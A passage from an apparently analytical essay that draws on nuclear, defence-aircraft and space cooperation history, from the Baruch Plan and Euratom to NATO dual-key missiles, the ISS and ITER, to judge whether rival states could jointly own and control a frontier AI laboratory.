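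Baruch's promise also depended on American domestic politics, because a later Congress could have refused to complete the final stage. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a history prepared for the House of Representatives, reports that to win confirmation without a hearing, Baruch had assured the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without the consent of Congress.

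The Soviet Union could also reject the deal and build its own bomb. Gromyko told the commission that the secret of atomic energy could not last indefinitely, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a N.Z. Press Association report from the time. In Fearon's terms, the United States was a declining power asking a rising one to give up the source of its future strength. In return, it offered to give up a monopoly that both governments expected to end.

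Moscow objected just as strongly to the form of the Authority. Wu quotes Gromyko calling international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". Gromyko thought it would let the Authority interfere in each state's own affairs. He would accept periodic inspections of declared plants but not inspectors who stayed in the country. The American side replied that states give up some sovereignty in every treaty, and do so freely for their common advantage.

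Losing the veto would have been dangerous for the Soviet Union. When the commission approved its first report in December 1946, based largely on American proposals, ten members voted in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. If the same majority had decided when to punish violations, Moscow could not have stopped it. But keeping the veto would have let any great power block punishment for its own violations. Any joint AI project with two rival members and several of one side's allies would face the same problem.

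By the time the United Nations suspended the talks in November 1949, the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. It is unclear whether a better schedule would have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think it had more than enough reasons to fail, including mistrust that had been growing since early 1945, and find that the American administration had given up hope by the middle of 1946. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. The failure is therefore weak evidence against joint ownership itself, and better evidence that staged disarmament stalls when the last stage depends on the stronger side's judgement and the weaker side can catch up without a deal.

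### Euratom owned the material, and France built a bomb

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg put a version of common ownership into practice in 1958, when the treaty founding the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) took effect.

Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes special fissile materials, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, "the property of the Community". Article 52 establishes a Supply Agency with the first option on materials produced in the member states and the sole right to conclude supply contracts. On paper, these terms are close to what the American consultants wanted for uranium.

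Other articles remove most of the practical effect of common ownership. Article 87 gives members and companies an "unlimited right of use and consumption" of materials that they have properly acquired, subject to rules on safety and safeguards. Safeguards check that users have not diverted material from its declared use, so they do not by themselves require a peaceful purpose. Article 84 exempts material for defence needs from these checks once a state is processing it specially for that purpose or has placed it in a military establishment. The Community owns only material that is subject to safeguards, so plutonium being processed for a French warhead was outside both the checks and common ownership.

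French officials had started preparing for a bomb before the Euratom treaty, and during the negotiations the French government had refused to give up the option. In April 1958, a little over three months after the treaty took effect, Prime Minister Félix Gaillard ordered preparations for a test in early 1960. France carried out the test in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 with plutonium from its own reactors at Marcoule, and did not have to seize anything or leave Euratom to do so.

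West Germany accepted the same treaty and built no bomb, but common ownership probably doesn't explain the difference. It had already promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, as part of the settlement that let it join NATO, and it relied on American protection.

The joint research programme did little better at holding the members together. Euratom built research centres and worked on its own heavy-water reactor, but the larger members kept their national programmes. France favoured natural-uranium reactors so that it would not need American enriched fuel, while West German and Italian companies turned to American designs. Each government also wanted contracts for its own industry in return for its contributions. When the second five-year research programme ended in 1967, the members could not agree on another and had to fund the work year by year.

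Buyers and sellers largely arranged their own uranium contracts too, and the Supply Agency approved them afterwards. France made some deals without the Agency, arguing that the treaty's supply rules had lapsed. In 1971, more than a decade after France acquired nuclear weapons, the European Court of Justice ruled that the rules still applied.

Euratom suggests that exemptions could weaken a joint AI laboratory. Governments would probably ask for a defence exemption even if the plan banned training outside the project. If a member then moved its best researchers and chips to its exempt programme, the project would own only the second-best systems.

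### Iran's share in Eurodif

Eurodif went further by giving several countries joint ownership of one large plant. France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden set up the company in 1973 to enrich uranium at Tricastin, in southern France. Sweden soon withdrew, and in 1975 Iran took over the Swedish share through a French-Iranian holding company called Sofidif. Iran owned 40 per cent of Sofidif, which owned 25 per cent of Eurodif, so Iran's indirect stake was 10 per cent. The Shah's government also lent France $1 billion towards the plant and was entitled to buy a tenth of its output.

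After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government halted most of its nuclear power programme, cancelled its orders from Eurodif and asked for its loan back. Eurodif demanded compensation for the cancelled orders and obtained a court order in Paris that froze the repayments. The two sides also went to arbitration under the International Chamber of Commerce. When Iran later changed its mind and asked for enriched uranium, France refused to deliver any.

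France began repaying the loan in 1986, while it was trying to free French hostages held by pro-Iranian groups in Lebanon. A settlement at the end of 1991 closed the dispute. France repaid about $1.6 billion, including interest, and Iran kept its indirect shareholding but received no uranium.

Iran's legal title had some value, since Iran eventually got its money back, though only after more than a decade and under unusual pressure. Its claim to the plant's output proved worthless because the plant and its product were in France. Iran weakened its own case by cancelling its orders first, so Eurodif is not a clear example of a host breaking its commitments. But even a partner that had paid on time could not have made France ship the fuel.

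A foreign government with shares in an American AI company, or with a contractual right to a tenth of the computing time in a joint data centre, would be in much the same position as Iran was in Eurodif. A court might award it damages years later, but these would not restore what it had lost if AI had changed the balance of power in the meantime. Iranian officials have also cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home, which suggests that cutting off one member could restart the race that a joint project was supposed to end.

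### Why Urenco held together

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing the centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the two main types of uranium, when they agreed to combine their work in the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970. The British and Dutch states each own a third of the resulting company, Urenco, and German power companies own the rest. A joint committee of the three governments supervises the company and decides unanimously on matters such as exports and the transfer of its technology.

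The unanimity rule has had some effect. In the late 1970s, Dutch politicians held up a contract to supply enriched uranium to Brazil because they wanted stricter controls on the plutonium that Brazil's reactors would produce from it. West Germany and Britain could not ignore the objection, since the work depended on a plant in the Netherlands and all three governments had to agree. The sale went ahead after long negotiations.

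West Germany was the Urenco member whose enrichment programme would have worried its neighbours most, because of its past and its advanced nuclear industry. Urenco's first plants were at Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in Britain, and no commercial plant opened in West Germany until 1985, at Gronau. For the company's first 15 years, West Germany therefore had a full share but no large plant that it could seize. Iran's position in Eurodif was similar, but West Germany also had its own centrifuge experts and could have built a plant at home if its partners had cut it off, which gave them good reason not to.

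Urenco also lets others use its centrifuges without learning how to make them. France now enriches uranium with Urenco-designed centrifuges supplied as "black boxes". A company jointly owned by Urenco and the French fuel industry makes and installs them, and the plant's operator does not get access to the technology inside. AI developers do something similar when they let customers query a model without giving them its weights. Urenco's black-box arrangement came too late to stop the engineer A. Q. Khan from taking centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s.

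Urenco's success owes a lot to favourable conditions. Its members were allies under American protection, and Britain already had nuclear weapons from a separate programme, so none of them needed to take over the company to be safe. The committee's veto restrained exports, which a government could give up without endangering itself. A rival that expected AI to decide its survival would be much more tempted to ignore a veto. The Urenco case suggests that the other partners could restrain such a state only if they could continue developing AI without it, using their own trained staff and enough working data centres on their own territory.

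## What did joint weapons programmes and shared nuclear forces show?

NATO members shared control of finished nuclear weapons as well as the plants that made their fuel. From 1958, European and American officers held separate keys to the same missiles, which is probably the closest precedent for splitting the keys to an AI system. Several of the same governments also tried to merge their armies and later built fighter aircraft together, which shows what a member could take when it left.

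### Two keys to one missile

In March 1957 the United States agreed in principle to base Thor missiles in Britain, each able to carry a nuclear warhead about 2,300 miles. The final agreement of 22 February 1958 made launching them "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments" (FCDO, 1958). Two days later the defence minister, Duncan Sandys, told Parliament that a launch would need a "joint positive decision" (Hansard, 1958), so neither government could treat the other's silence as consent. Sixty Thors went to 20 Royal Air Force squadrons. British crews manned them while Americans maintained the warheads (Kirtland Air Force Base, *This week in history US and UK declared Thor IRBMs operational*).

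A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither government could fire alone. London had a veto over sixty missiles but could not use them if Washington wanted to stay out of a war. The veto also did not cover the bombers and submarines that the United States could send from elsewhere. A member holding one key to a joint AI model would be in a similar position if its partner kept training models of its own.

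Britain also sought a greater say through agreements on consultation. In June 1958 Prime Minister Macmillan and President Eisenhower secretly agreed how their governments would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain, or British forces with American warheads. *A matter of joint decision* describes how later prime ministers and presidents updated and reaffirmed this agreement. But declassified papers published by the National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington, show that the US government wanted to keep these understandings loose so that they would not limit its freedom of action, and secret so that other allies would not ask for the same.

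France did not consider a veto enough. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the 1960 debate, it refused to allow American nuclear weapons on its territory for any forces unless it had primary control of the weapons.

Allies also had no right to keep the weapons. The United States stationed Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey on similar terms. To end the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, President Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet Union that he would remove the missiles in Turkey. The Turkish government did not know about the promise, although it held one of the keys. The missiles were gone by the following April.

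### Who really held the weapons

According to *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21*, American officials believed that the president could not give nuclear weapons to allies in peacetime without a treaty or the approval of both houses of Congress. American troops therefore had to keep custody of the warheads at allied bases. In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited more than fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries to see how this worked. In a letter to Kennedy the following February, the committee called the custody system "fictional" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961).

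Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them. At one airbase he found German fighter-bombers armed with American bombs and, as he remembered it, German pilots in virtual control of them. He asked the young American soldier on guard what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, and Agnew told him to shoot the bombs, according to the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*.

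A State Department observer joined another tour in April 1962 and described the Jupiter sites in *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962). Three missiles stood upright at each site with their warheads attached, ready to launch within fifteen minutes. Host-country troops controlled the gate and guarded the missiles. One American normally patrolled inside the fence to watch the warheads, carrying a pistol for his own protection. An American officer in the launch van wore the keys to all three missiles. The host's launch key stayed in a safe until an authenticated NATO order arrived.

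The observer called American custody of the Jupiter warheads "essentially symbolic". Allied forces could take weapons already mounted on missiles or aircraft whenever they felt they needed them, and he found no effective plan to stop them. He thought that once the American officer was out of the way, a determined host crew could eventually reach the wiring and launch a missile. The Americans could not lower a missile to the ground without the host's crew, and flying all the warheads out of one country would have taken 45 hours.

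The rules required both governments to agree to a launch, but the host had the site, the missiles and nearly all the armed men, so the American key was mostly a legal formality. A joint AI project could have the same weakness if its rules required several governments to approve each use but one government's police and technicians ran the building. According to the observer, mixed staffing did help to enforce the rule against any American being alone with a weapon, because allied personnel worked so closely with the weapons.

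### Electronic locks

Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to put locks on them, according to the National Security Archive. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered "permissive links", later called permissive action links, for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which contained the order, covered weapons assigned to both American and allied forces.

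Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four possible aims in order of difficulty: to stop a mentally ill individual, to meet the legal requirements of American control, to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. The locks then available could largely achieve the first and would deter unauthorised use in a crisis. Wiesner did not think they could fully achieve the last, because a thief with enough time might work around them. To prevent that, the weapon would have to destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

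Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would have an electro-mechanical lock that opened only with a numerical code. Some bombs would have a simpler combination lock over the socket for the arming plug until engineers had a better device. After its tour, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had urged the use of electronic devices, but it worried about fitting them to every type of weapon before anyone had operational experience. The government asked for $23.3 million to develop and produce the devices.

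With the codes held at a higher headquarters, the American veto no longer depended on one soldier's resolve. The locks did not strengthen the ally's position, because the United States designed them and controlled the codes. The ally could still refuse by holding back its pilots or launch crews, as before. In a joint AI project, too, the government that made the locks and issued the codes would have the stronger veto.

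However, an encrypted model would be safer to leave on a partner's territory than a locked warhead, though only while the model is in storage. A state could take the warhead apart and keep its plutonium or enriched uranium, but it could not use encrypted weights without the key.

### A common army and a mixed crew

Some European governments had tried a more complete solution than keys. In 1950 France proposed a European army so that West Germany could rearm without having a national army. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952. The Community would have had a common budget and an authority above the governments. West German soldiers would all have had to serve in the joint force, while France and other members with overseas commitments could have kept some troops outside it. Members would have needed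 the authority's permission to make certain weapons, including nuclear ones.

Four of the six countries ratified the European Defence Community treaty. In August 1954 the French National Assembly refused to continue debating it, which killed a plan France had proposed. Many deputies did not want to give up control of the French army, Britain had declined to join, and the end of the Korean War had made German rearmament seem less urgent. West Germany joined NATO the next year with a national army, subject to limits on the weapons it could make. France had wanted shared control to restrain Germany, but the treaty would have restrained France too. A leading AI state might react the same way when it saw how far a joint project restricted its own programme.

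The Multilateral Force was an American attempt to share nuclear weapons with its allies without giving any of them their own. In its best-known version, 25 surface ships would each have carried eight Polaris missiles and a crew from at least three countries, so that no country could have taken a ship for itself. Firing the missiles would still have needed American consent. Washington was unsure how much the allies wanted this. In June 1963, *Evidence of Satisfaction or Dissatisfaction in European NATO Countries* (Hughes, 1963), a State Department memorandum, collected evidence on whether they minded having no share in owning or controlling nuclear weapons.

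The US Navy tested a multinational crew on the destroyer *Claude V. Ricketts* from mid-1964 to the end of 1965. About half the crew were American, and the rest came from West Germany, Italy, Greece, Turkey, the Netherlands and Britain. The navy called the trial a success, and it did show that sailors from seven countries could run a warship together. But the ship carried no Polaris missiles, so the trial did not test whether sailors would disobey their own governments in a crisis to keep a weapon under joint control.

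President Johnson stopped pressing for NATO's proposed Multilateral Force in December 1964, a year before the trial of a mixed-nationality crew ended. France opposed the force, Britain preferred its own plan, and European members would have paid for ships whose missiles they could not fire without American approval. NATO later set up the Nuclear Planning Group, where allies discuss nuclear policy but do not jointly own weapons.

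### What cooperation costs

In joint aircraft programmes, governments mostly argued about money, design and jobs. A common rule gives each country's industry work in proportion to the country's orders or funding. The Eurofighter began with planned orders for 765 aircraft. Britain and West Germany each wanted 250, Italy 165 and Spain 100, so they divided the work roughly 33, 33, 21 and 13 per cent. A government that wanted more work for its factories had a reason to overstate how many aircraft it would buy, and the four later cut the total to 620. Each country also assembled its own aircraft, so the partners paid for four final assembly lines.

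The defence economist Keith Hartley uses a rule of thumb that total development costs grow with the square root of the number of partners, and development time with the cube root. With four partners, development would cost twice as much as a national project, but each partner would pay half what it would have paid alone. A project that would take one country ten years would take four countries almost sixteen. The rule is only approximate, because nobody can observe how much a country would have spent, or how long it would have taken, to build an aircraft alone.

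Britain's National Audit Office reported in *Management of the Typhoon project* (2011) that development and production would cost £20.2 billion, £3.5 billion more than first approved, for 160 aircraft instead of 232. The cost of each aircraft had risen by 75 per cent, partly because fixed costs were spread over fewer of them. The Typhoon entered British service in 2003, four and a half years late. But cooperation does not explain all such delays. France built the Rafale alone, and its air force declared the first Rafale squadron operational in 2006, about ten years late.

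If Hartley's rule held for a joint AI laboratory with two members, a year's work would take about fifteen months. That delay could matter because Goldstein and Salib's plan depends on the joint laboratory staying ahead of everyone else. A laboratory that trained one model with one team would probably lose less time than an aircraft programme spread over four countries' factories, but the delay would grow if each government insisted on its own share of the research, data centres and contracts.

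### France leaves twice

France was one of five countries planning a joint European fighter in the early 1980s. It wanted a lighter aircraft that could operate from a carrier, with a French engine and a leading role for the manufacturer Dassault, while the others wanted a heavier fighter for air defence. In August 1985 Britain, West Germany and Italy agreed to go ahead without France, and Spain joined them soon afterwards. Dassault was already building a demonstrator, which flew in July 1986 and led to the Rafale. France could leave because it had an aircraft company, an engine company and a government willing to fund a fighter alone.

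The next attempt failed because of the same problem. In 2018 Airbus and Dassault agreed to develop a new fighter together, and Spain later joined France and Germany in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which was also to include drones and a shared data network. Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce* (2026) reported that the French and German governments had given up on the joint aircraft eight years after the companies' agreement.

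Dassault wanted 80 per cent of the work on FCAS, arguing that it had the better technology, while Germany wanted the equal shares set out in the existing agreements, according to Portal Obronny's *Koniec programu FCAS. Francja ujawnia plany budowy następcy Rafale*. The two sides also argued over who could use the inventions. France needed an aircraft that could carry its next nuclear missile and land on its next carrier, and Germany needed neither capability, according to Defence24's *France buries FCAS and moves alone on Rafale’s successor*.

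France is planning a national fighter that would fly conventional missions by 2040. *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (Defense News, 2026) reports that General Jérôme Bellanger, the head of the French air force, told a parliamentary committee in October that the years spent on FCAS "haven't been wasted", because French teams had made progress on stealth, drones and communications and could continue alone. Dassault's chief executive has said his company could do the work for "well below" €50 billion. That figure is hard to compare with the estimate of more than €100 billion for all of FCAS, which included much more than a fighter, and Dassault would benefit from the contract. *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse* (Singsit, 2026) reports that Airbus, seven other German companies and a group of Spanish firms have started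 their own effort. Bellanger still wants to work with Germany on the data network.

### Turkey is expelled

Turkey became a development partner in the American-led F-35 fighter programme in 2002, contributing $175 million, and later planned to buy 100 aircraft. Its companies made more than 900 parts, about six or seven per cent of the industrial work. In 2017 it agreed to buy the Russian S-400 air defence system. The Pentagon argued that operating both could help Russia learn how to detect the F-35. Turkey disputed this and proposed a joint technical working group, but Washington refused. The first S-400 parts arrived on 12 July 2019, and five days later the United States announced that Turkey was out of the programme, according to Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia*.

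Six F-35s built for Turkey are still in storage in the United States. The Pentagon took time to find other suppliers, and Turkish companies' contracts largely ran until 2022. Turkey kept its factories and the skills they had gained, and it is developing its own stealth fighter, the Kaan. Newdick (2026) reports in *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* that the project has had trouble securing engines.

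On 1 December 2026 President Trump said that Turkey had agreed to give up its Russian S-400s and would get its F-35s. The State Department told Newdick that the American position had not changed. A 2019 law bars the transfer of F-35s to Turkey while it has the S-400s. Nobody has announced a buyer for the S-400s, and Russia's foreign minister has said that any transfer of them to a third country would need Moscow's approval.

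| Member that left | Who decided | What it kept | What it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, European fighter, 1985 | France, after failing to get its terms | Its demonstrator, engine and aircraft industry | Partners to share development costs |
| Turkey, F-35, 2019 | The United States | Factories and skills in making parts | The aircraft it had ordered and future work |
| France and Germany, FCAS, 2026 | Both governments | What their own teams had learned | A joint fighter and a shared budget |

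Because France could build a complete aircraft, it was able to leave and design a fighter to its own requirements. Turkey could build only parts of one and had to look for a replacement after it was expelled. The Americans removed it even though losing its share of the work caused them some inconvenience. In an AI project, a member with its own laboratories and data centres could leave as France did, but one that supplied only money, data or some of the chips could find itself in Turkey's position.

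### A programme of equal partners

Britain, Italy and Japan started the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in December 2022 and plan to have a new fighter in service from 2035. BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese group each own a third of the programme's joint company, Edgewing, according to TSN's *Британія, Італія та Японія створюють винищувач нового покоління*. Japan has a particular reason to want equal access, because when it developed its F-2 fighter with American companies, the United States withheld the flight-control software and Japan had to write its own.

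The partners gave Edgewing a £4.6 billion contract in July 2026 (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*). It pays for design work until the end of 2027 and does not commit anyone to buying aircraft, according to 24 Kanal's *Великобритания, Италия и Япония выделили 4,6 миллиарда фунтов на истребитель шестого поколения*. The British government had found its money two days earlier, on the day the project's cash was due to run out (Kington, *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow*). UA.News' *Britain, Italy and Japan confirm GCAP participation* reports that a British minister has since said all three countries remain committed. Each will choose its own drones to fly with the aircraft, which removes one possible dispute. It is too early to tell whether equal shares will hold when the much larger production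 bills arrive.

### Allies are an easy case

No ally is known to have seized an American nuclear weapon, even in the years before the weapons had locks, when custody was "fictional". Like Urenco's members, the allies relied on American protection, and an ally that stole a warhead would have risked losing that protection when it needed it most. Custody this weak could fail quickly between rivals, because neither would rely on the other for protection.

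The United States and the Soviet Union never shared keys to their nuclear weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the new American weapon locks in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to fit its own. Each side then locked its own weapons, and neither could stop the other from firing. Both gained because each feared an accidental or unauthorised launch by the other. Sharing the idea of a lock did not require them to trust each other with the keys, and rival states could similarly exchange methods for securing models while keeping their AI programmes separate.

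Sharing nuclear forces among allies could also alarm a rival. The Soviet Union objected to the Multilateral Force because it thought the force could give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later barred nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". An American-led AI partnership could alarm China in the same way.

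The aircraft programmes suggest that rivals would struggle even with ordinary disagreements about design, jobs and inventions, since governments with a common enemy could not always settle them. Fear might keep rivals in a joint programme longer than France and Germany stayed, because neither would want to restart a race. But it would also make leaving much more dangerous. When Bellanger said that French teams would use what they had learned to continue alone, Germany had no reason to fear an attack. If China or the United States said the same about a joint AI laboratory, the other might expect its chances in a war to fall soon, which in Fearon's model is when a state has most reason to strike first.

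## Do joint projects between adversaries survive a political break?

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, built spacecraft and planned a fusion reactor together while aiming nuclear missiles at each other. Some of their projects outlasted invasions and sanctions, while others ended at the first serious dispute. Two common explanations for why some survive are that neither partner can run the project without the other, and that governments tolerate projects with little military value. Frontier AI has great military value, so a joint AI project would probably have to rely on mutual dependence alone.

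### Apollo–Soyuz

President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed in May 1972 to dock spacecraft from their two countries in orbit. An American Apollo and a Soviet Soyuz docked on 17 July 1975, and for two days the crews visited each other's ships.

Engineers from both countries designed the docking mechanism so that either ship could play the active role, and each country built its own version. The cabin air was harder to match, because Apollo used pure oxygen at about a third of normal pressure and Soyuz used ordinary air at normal pressure. A cosmonaut who crossed over directly would have risked the bends, so the Americans built an airlock to go between the ships and the Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz to about two-thirds of normal.

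The Apollo-Soyuz flight required some uncomfortable disclosures. Soviet engineers had to explain to NASA that three cosmonauts had died on Soyuz 11 in 1971 because a valve opened and let out the air. They also showed American astronauts the launch site at Baikonur. But NASA learned of the Soviets' December 1974 rehearsal flight only after it had launched.

Senator William Proxmire questioned whether the Soviet equipment and flight controllers used in the Apollo-Soyuz mission were safe, and other critics feared that the Soviet Union would take home American technology. The mission's design limited the risk to American technology, because each side needed to know how the other's ship behaved where the two met and could keep most of the rest to itself. Two laboratories training one AI model together could not limit disclosure in this way, because they would be pooling their training methods.

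In 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to study docking the Space Shuttle with a Salyut station. The Carter administration did little to advance the idea, partly because of concerns about human rights and technology transfer, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 made it politically impossible. In 1982 President Reagan let the broader space agreement expire in protest at martial law in Poland. Neither country lost anything it was using. An American shuttle first docked with a Russian station in June 1995, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

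Some quieter cooperation continued through the same years. American biology experiments flew on Soviet satellites, and in 1982 the two countries, with Canada and France, began using satellites to find ships and aircraft in distress.

### The International Space Station

The Clinton administration invited Russia to join the American-led space station in 1993, hoping to save money and to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills elsewhere. Fifteen governments signed the station's founding agreement in January 1998. Each partner owns and controls the parts it supplies and may leave on a year's notice, so the legal terms do little to prevent a withdrawal.

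The American and Russian sides of the International Space Station depend on each other to keep it running. Thin air at the station's altitude constantly slows it down, and without regular pushes it would eventually fall. Russian engines, with fuel brought by Russian cargo ships, have provided most of those pushes. American gyroscopes hold the station steady, but they gradually reach the limit of what they can absorb, and Russian thrusters help to reset them. American solar panels generate most of the electricity, including some for the Russian segment.

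NASA did not set out to create this mutual dependence. Members of Congress objected to relying on Russia for anything essential. Zvezda, the Russian module containing the living quarters, arrived about two years late, and NASA had paid for a backup propulsion module in case it never came.

The International Space Station partnership faced its first real test in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. NASA cut off most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. It had retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, so its astronauts could reach the station only on Russian Soyuz ships. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister under US sanctions, suggested that the Americans use a trampoline, but Russia kept selling them seats. The United States had no replacement until May 2020, nine years after the Shuttle retired, when the American company SpaceX first carried astronauts to the station.

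After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, publicly asked who would keep the International Space Station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. That July, his successor announced that Russia would leave the station after 2024, but the same month Roscosmos and NASA agreed to carry each other's crew members. They have since extended the arrangement four times, most recently to 2030 at the Americans' request, according to Коммерсантъ's *«Роскосмос» и NASA в четвертый раз продлили перекрестные полеты на МКС*. At least one Russian and one American are always on the station, so that each segment has someone trained to run it even if one country's spacecraft cannot fly.

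Russia's departure date has also moved. In July 2026 the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, announced that the two countries would operate the station through 2030 (The Moscow Times, *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030*, 2026). In September he told the Russian prime minister that Russia would keep its segment running two years longer than planned, again because the Americans had asked (Infobae, *Rusia aprueba extender la explotación de su segmento en la EEI*, 2026). The two countries have a joint plan to end the station's flight in late 2030, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). NASA has hired SpaceX to build the vehicle that will bring it down.

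Meanwhile both sides have been reducing their dependence on each other. An American cargo ship raised the station's orbit in 2022, and SpaceX's Dragon did so in 2024. Russia plans to launch the first module of its own station in 2028, and Infobae puts the whole project's cost at about 610 billion roubles, or $6.35 billion. If each side can soon manage alone, the years after 2030 will show whether they keep cooperating when they no longer need to. Vedomosti reports that Russia is willing to discuss mutual emergency help between the two countries' future stations.

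### ITER

ITER is an experimental reactor in southern France, which its members are building to show that nuclear fusion can produce useful energy. Soviet and Western scientists had exchanged fusion results since the late 1950s, but an earlier joint reactor project, INTOR, whose teams met in Vienna only two to four times a year, never reached a real design. In Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev called for the widest practicable cooperation on fusion, which gave the effort the political push it had lacked, according to ITER (2025).

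The United States nevertheless left after Congress cut off funding in 1998. The planned machine was expected to cost about $10 billion, and some American physicists doubted that it would work. The other members redesigned it at roughly half the cost. The United States returned in 2003, when China and South Korea also joined, and India followed in 2005. The seven members signed the present agreement in November 2006. The American departure had more to do with budgets and doubts about the physics than with hostility, and it shows that the remaining members could carry on without a founder.

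Europe, as host, covers 45.5 per cent of ITER's construction cost, and the other six members, including the United States, China and Russia, cover 9.1 per cent each (EPRS, 2026). EPRS, the European Parliament's research service, puts the total at €18 billion to €22 billion. Members make nine-tenths of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings rather than cash, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

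This arrangement is called contribution in kind, and it lets each government pay its own industry and keep the skills. South Korea made four of the nine sections of the reactor's main steel vessel and Europe made five, according to 24 Канал's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. Russia rebuilt its superconductor industry to supply the project, according to Юрьева's *Лихачев оценил готовность реакторного комплекса ИТЭР в 85%*. Sharing out the work makes assembly harder, since parts from different factories have to fit. In 2026 ITER finished a three-year campaign to correct the edges where the vessel's sections will be welded.

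A joint AI project could likewise give each member a real part of the work, so that a member shut out by its partners would still have something. But the skills each member gained would also help it continue alone. Alexey Likhachev, the head of Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom, sees signs of a new fusion race as commercial use gets closer, with China and the United States building their own machines, according to the Russian newspaper Vzglyad (2026). Russia is designing one too, and might start it up in the 2030s.

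Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, as other European projects cut their Russian ties, Science|Business described "deafening silence" from ITER. That November Russia shipped one of the reactor's six giant ring magnets to France, according to Euronews' *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France* (2022). By June 2026 Russian specialists had installed three plasma-heating units that Russia delivered in 2022, according to Anadolu Agency (2026). That same month, ITER's director-general signed an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, a Russian nuclear research centre, on joint research and the training of young scientists (ITER, 2026).

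Russian involvement is now set to continue into the next decade. The trade site RusCable (2026) reported on 30 November that a Rosatom institute had agreed to get its electrical equipment working at the ITER site by 2031. The institute's deputy head said sanctions had made the negotiations slow and difficult. The director of Russia's ITER agency expects the experience to be useful in Russia's own fusion projects.

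Russia has stayed in ITER partly for legal reasons. ITER's rules give the other members no way to expel it. Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* reports that the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, told members of the European Parliament that a state can leave only by its own choice. The 2006 agreement lets members other than the host withdraw once it has been in force for ten years, but a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost. A joint AI project might copy both rules, but a ban on expulsion would also protect a member that was secretly training its own model.

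ITER's members face a long wait whatever their politics. Under the current schedule, experiments with hydrogen and deuterium start in 2034, the reactor reaches full magnetic energy in 2036, and fusion with deuterium and tritium begins in 2039. Likhachev estimates that the reactor complex is 85 per cent complete.

### China and NASA

China never joined the space station, and American law makes it very hard for NASA to work with China on anything else. Congress passed the Wolf Amendment in 2011 and has renewed it in NASA's annual budgets. *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes it as a ban on using NASA grant money for bilateral collaboration with Chinese entities. Exceptions require the approval of Congress and the FBI, according to Taiwan's Liberty Times (2026). The ban covers bilateral work, so it has not kept the United States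 and China from both belonging to ITER.

The restrictions have been growing. In May 2026 a House committee reported that hundreds of NASA-funded papers might have broken the Wolf Amendment, and its chairman and a Republican senator proposed barring recipients of any federal research money from working with blacklisted Chinese organisations. A separate White House budget office rule, due to start in December, would in effect extend the amendment to every federal agency, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites The Washington Post. Unless it made an exception, the rule would presumably bar a federally funded joint AI laboratory with China.

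In 1992 the Chinese government approved a crewed programme that was meant to lead to a space station, so Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026) overstates the Wolf Amendment's role in China's decision to build its own station, Tiangong. Exclusion from the International Space Station did remove one reason for China to wait or to join someone else's project. Tiangong now rivals the ageing international station, according to WTOP's *Una nueva carrera espacial se desarrolla en el polo sur* (2026), and if no successor is ready by 2030, it could be the only station with a permanent crew. The ban may have slowed the flow of American technology to China, but it did not stop China from catching up.

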